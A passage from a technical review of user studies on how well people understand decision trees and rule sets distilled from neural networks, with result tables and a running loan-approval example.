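Supporters of distillation often assume that people can understand a tree because each step is a simple test. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues, for example, describe decision trees as intrinsically interpretable because a user can follow the path to a decision (*Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, 2021). Lage, Chen and colleagues object that researchers often judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to the researchers themselves, and they call for controlled experiments with readers (*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, 2019).

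Experiments on how well people understand the rules can measure different abilities. One is following a tree from an input to its answer, as a loan officer might do with an applicant's details. Another is predicting what the network will do with a new applicant, which requires that the tree match the network and that the officer rely on the tree. A third is noticing that the network is wrong, for instance that it approves people with collateral who don't repay. An officer can follow every rule and still miss this error, because noticing it takes knowledge about borrowers that the rules don't contain.

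### Tables, trees and lists

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, compared three ways of presenting rules for credit scoring. Business students with no experience of any of them classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, speed and confidence, and the results favoured decision tables. A table for the loan network looks like this, with a dash where the value doesn't matter:

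| Collateral | Steady income | Clean record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | – | – | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | – | refuse |

Each row is one of the four paths of the tree that tests collateral first, and exactly one row applies to each applicant. A different layout can therefore help readers even when the rules stay the same.

Other comparisons had different results. Lage and colleagues mention an older study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. Bastani and colleagues tested their extracted trees on people with a background in programming or machine learning. Confalonieri and colleagues report that these participants answered at least as accurately with the trees as with rule lists, although the trees were much larger. Some participants struggled with the lists because each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones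 do.

### What slows readers down

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 researchers, staff and students in computing to answer questions about trees that classify animals. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves. All 69 did the first task in the table, and 52 did the rest.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
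| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Say which attributes must change to reach a given class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Almost everyone could follow a small tree to its answer. Finding something unexpected in the tree was much harder, and experience mattered more. People with a doctorate in data mining were right 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students.

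The depth of the leaf a person had to reach affected speed and perceived difficulty more than the number of leaves did. Greater depth made classification significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons that kept the number of leaves and branches the same. Extra leaves also slowed people down, but hardly at all when the answer was near the root. Negation had an even larger effect than depth. People were slower and less accurate when they checked a negated statement, so Piltaver and colleagues advise avoiding negations where possible. Negations are hard to avoid in a tree, where a path can consist mostly of them, as in "not C, and A, and not B".

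Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated a tree with 4 leaves 1.92 points more comprehensible than one with 10. They preferred a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54.

Lage and colleagues studied sets of if-then rules instead of trees. They invented rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants worked out a recommendation from the rules, checked a suggested one, or said whether changing one observation would affect whether the suggestion was right. The table shows how much longer people took with each change to the rules, as a range across the food and medical versions.

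| Change to the rules | Extra time per answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 1.6 to 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Concepts defined separately instead of written out where they apply | 7.9 to 13 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 s |

The effect of repetition was not statistically significant, and the effects of lines and output terms were significant in only one version. New concepts clearly slowed people down in both versions, especially when the rules defined them separately. A loan rule set that first defines "sound finances" as income and record together, then says "approve if collateral or sound finances", would therefore probably take longer to use than one that spells out the conditions. Rules that keep a network's intermediate layers, such as those of Trieu and Son, may have this drawback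 because every intermediate condition is a new concept. However, each defined concept appeared only twice in the experiment, and a definition that shortens twenty rules might be worth learning.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed. They analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. They suspect that many of those people were rushing to get paid, but the results still describe only people who had shown that they could use the rules.

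### Reading trees distilled from networks

Confalonieri and colleagues tested trees that TREPAN had extracted from two neural networks, one for loans and one for heart disease. They compared these with trees from their own version of TREPAN, which prefers tests on general concepts because people may find these more familiar. It uses an *ontology*, a formal hierarchy of concepts, and multiplies a test's usual score by

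log(n) / log(N),

where N is the number of concepts in the ontology and n is the number that fall under the tested concept, counting the concept itself. In an ontology with 13 concepts, a test on a concept with n = 2 keeps only 27% of its score. A feature missing from the ontology scores 0, so the tree never uses it.

The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. Most knew something about decision trees, and 28 had a doctorate. The trees had up to 30 tests.

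| Task | TREPAN | TREPAN with ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% correct, 43 s | 94% correct, 24 s |
| Say whether a feature can affect the decision | 78% correct, 28 s | 90% correct, 21 s |
| Say what would change the decision | 49% correct, 117 s | 67% correct, 58 s |

The last task matters most to someone the network has refused. This well-educated group got it wrong about half the time with ordinary TREPAN trees, and still a third of the time with the better trees.

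The ontology made the trees easier to use, partly by restricting which features they could include. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history, so the small loan tree left it out. An applicant can use that tree quickly and still not learn whether the network uses credit history. Measuring fidelity did not help detect the omission, because fidelity fell by only about one percentage point or less.

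In this experiment, a person's answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's, even if the network's answer was different. The tree matched the network in about 90% of cases on average. If readers' mistakes are unrelated to the tree's, someone who reads the tree correctly 94% of the time will predict the network correctly about 85% of the time.

### Predicting the network

*Editable XAI* (2026) directly measured how well people could predict a network's output. Its 43 participants, aged 19 to 30 and recruited at a university, estimated a network's predictions about people's income, house prices and heart disease. They worked with four or five attributes per task and trees of at most 16 leaves and four levels. For each of 20 cases per task, they gave one estimate without the tree and another with the tree in view.

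The researchers divided the participants into three groups. One group could only read the tree. The second wrote and edited its own rules, which software converted into an equivalent network. The third could also ask the software to improve its rules by adjusting thresholds or rearranging the tree. Before starting, everyone saw a guideline rule based on different data from the original network's training data, so that what participants had learned would conflict with what that network did.

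The table shows how often participants predicted the network's answer, first without the tree and then with it.

| Task | Reading only | Writing rules | Writing with software help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% / 77.1% | 80.6% / 87.5% | 81.4% / 91.9% |
| House prices | 61.6% / 61.9% | 82.5% / 89.6% | 80.6% / 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% / 74.4% | 89.2% / 92.8% | 84.4% / 93.9% |

The first group's results are the most worrying for anyone who relies on distilled trees. The trees matched their networks in about 97% of cases, so a person who followed the tree should have scored close to that. People in this group, who could only read the tree, scored between 62% and 77% with it in front of them. On house prices, showing them the tree made practically no difference.

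These trees were about as small as those that Piltaver's respondents followed almost without error, so size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Some participants may have answered according to the guideline or their own beliefs. One complained that extra bedrooms lowered the predicted price, when "logically it should be high". Participants with less experience of trees than Piltaver's respondents may also have misread them. The experiment can't separate these causes, but it shows that readers won't necessarily use a faithful tree to predict a network's output when the tree contradicts what they expect.

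The two groups that wrote rules did far better, and the researchers attribute this to active learning. But editing the rules also changed the network, so these participants were predicting a network built from rules they had written themselves. One said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Their scores therefore don't show that editing helps people understand a network that already exists. The researchers could have made a fairer comparison by asking a fourth group to read and predict the networks that other participants had edited.

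Changing the network also lowered its accuracy on data like that used to train the original. On such data, accuracy was 78.9% for the reading group's networks, 59.8% for those built from people's own rules, and 69.9% with software help. On data like that behind the guideline, the reading group's networks were the least accurate, at 49.5%, compared with 71.4% for those built from people's own rules and 75.7% with software help. Software help also cut the average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes. Editing is a promising way to make a model follow a person's knowledge, but whether the model improves depends on whether that knowledge fits the cases the model will face.

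### Noticing that the network is wrong

None of these experiments measured how often readers of a tree notice the network's mistakes. Piltaver's task of finding an unusual property comes closest, but an unusual property can be correct, as with a bird that can't fly. Lage's participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. That skill would help someone notice when a network disagrees with the rules distilled from it, but not when both are wrong.

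There is some reason to expect people to trust explanations too readily. Lage and colleagues cite a study of software that advises doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also made people rely on the software too much. In *Editable XAI*, participants accepted about 90% of the software's suggested edits. Those suggestions may have been good, but the study didn't test how many bad ones participants would accept.

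Researchers could run a simple, direct test by giving loan officers trees that faithfully describe networks with known faults and counting how many faults the officers find. They would also need to count how often the officers object to correct rules, because an officer who objected to every rule would find every fault.

### Leaf count as a measure of readability

Experiments with readers are slow, so researchers usually count leaves, tests or conditions instead. Piltaver's results support counting leaves for small trees. Across 11 trees, the number of leaves had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average rating of how hard a tree was to understand, compared with 0.57 for depth.

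But a rating of a whole tree is a poor guide to how long a person needs for one case. At the bank where 5% of applicants have collateral, the tree that tests collateral first has only four leaves, so it is better for an auditor who has to read every rule. The tree that tests income first has five leaves but uses an average of 2.25 tests per applicant instead of 2.43, so it is better for a clerk who processes applications.

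Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that adds up the number of branches at each node on the way to a leaf and weights each leaf by the share of cases that reach it. With two branches per node, this is twice the average number of tests, the quantity that tree regularisation keeps low. The measure's correlation with people's ratings was 0.94. *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension* describes a model trained to predict how well people will understand a tree from the tree's characteristics. In experiments on Crohn's disease, people understood the trees better and classified cases better when the trees were chosen this way.

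All such measures are less certain for trees larger than the ones people have tried. The largest tree in these experiments has 30 two-way tests and therefore 31 leaves. The pruned lunar-lander tree is about that size, with 32 leaves, but the power-grid tree has 100 and the trees for communicating agents have about 1,800. Ringer and Tokic note that a larger tree with clear attributes may be easier to read than a smaller one without them.

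### Reading one path at a time

One argument for large trees is that a reader can understand a single decision without reading the whole tree. The experiments support this, since the depth of the relevant leaf affected readers more than the number of leaves did. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has only ten tests on each path, and removing redundant tests can shorten the path further. The argument doesn't work for the part and-or graph, because the parse of a single image contains about 3,800 units.

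Reading single paths also leaves some questions unanswered. A refused applicant needs to know which other paths lead to approval, and people found this kind of question hard even in trees with at most 30 tests. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank ever approves people with a bad record has to check every approving path. Piltaver's respondents needed 17.8 seconds to classify one animal. At that rate, checking 1,800 paths would take about nine hours, and paths with 15 tests would take longer. The auditor would also have to remember the earlier paths to notice that a condition such as collateral was missing from all of them.

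Software can do much of this work. It can list the changes that would reverse a decision, or search every path for a particular fault, as the solver did for the Pong controller. But someone has to think of the fault first. People noticed the strange rule about diabetes patients with nail infections by reading it and wondering why it was there.
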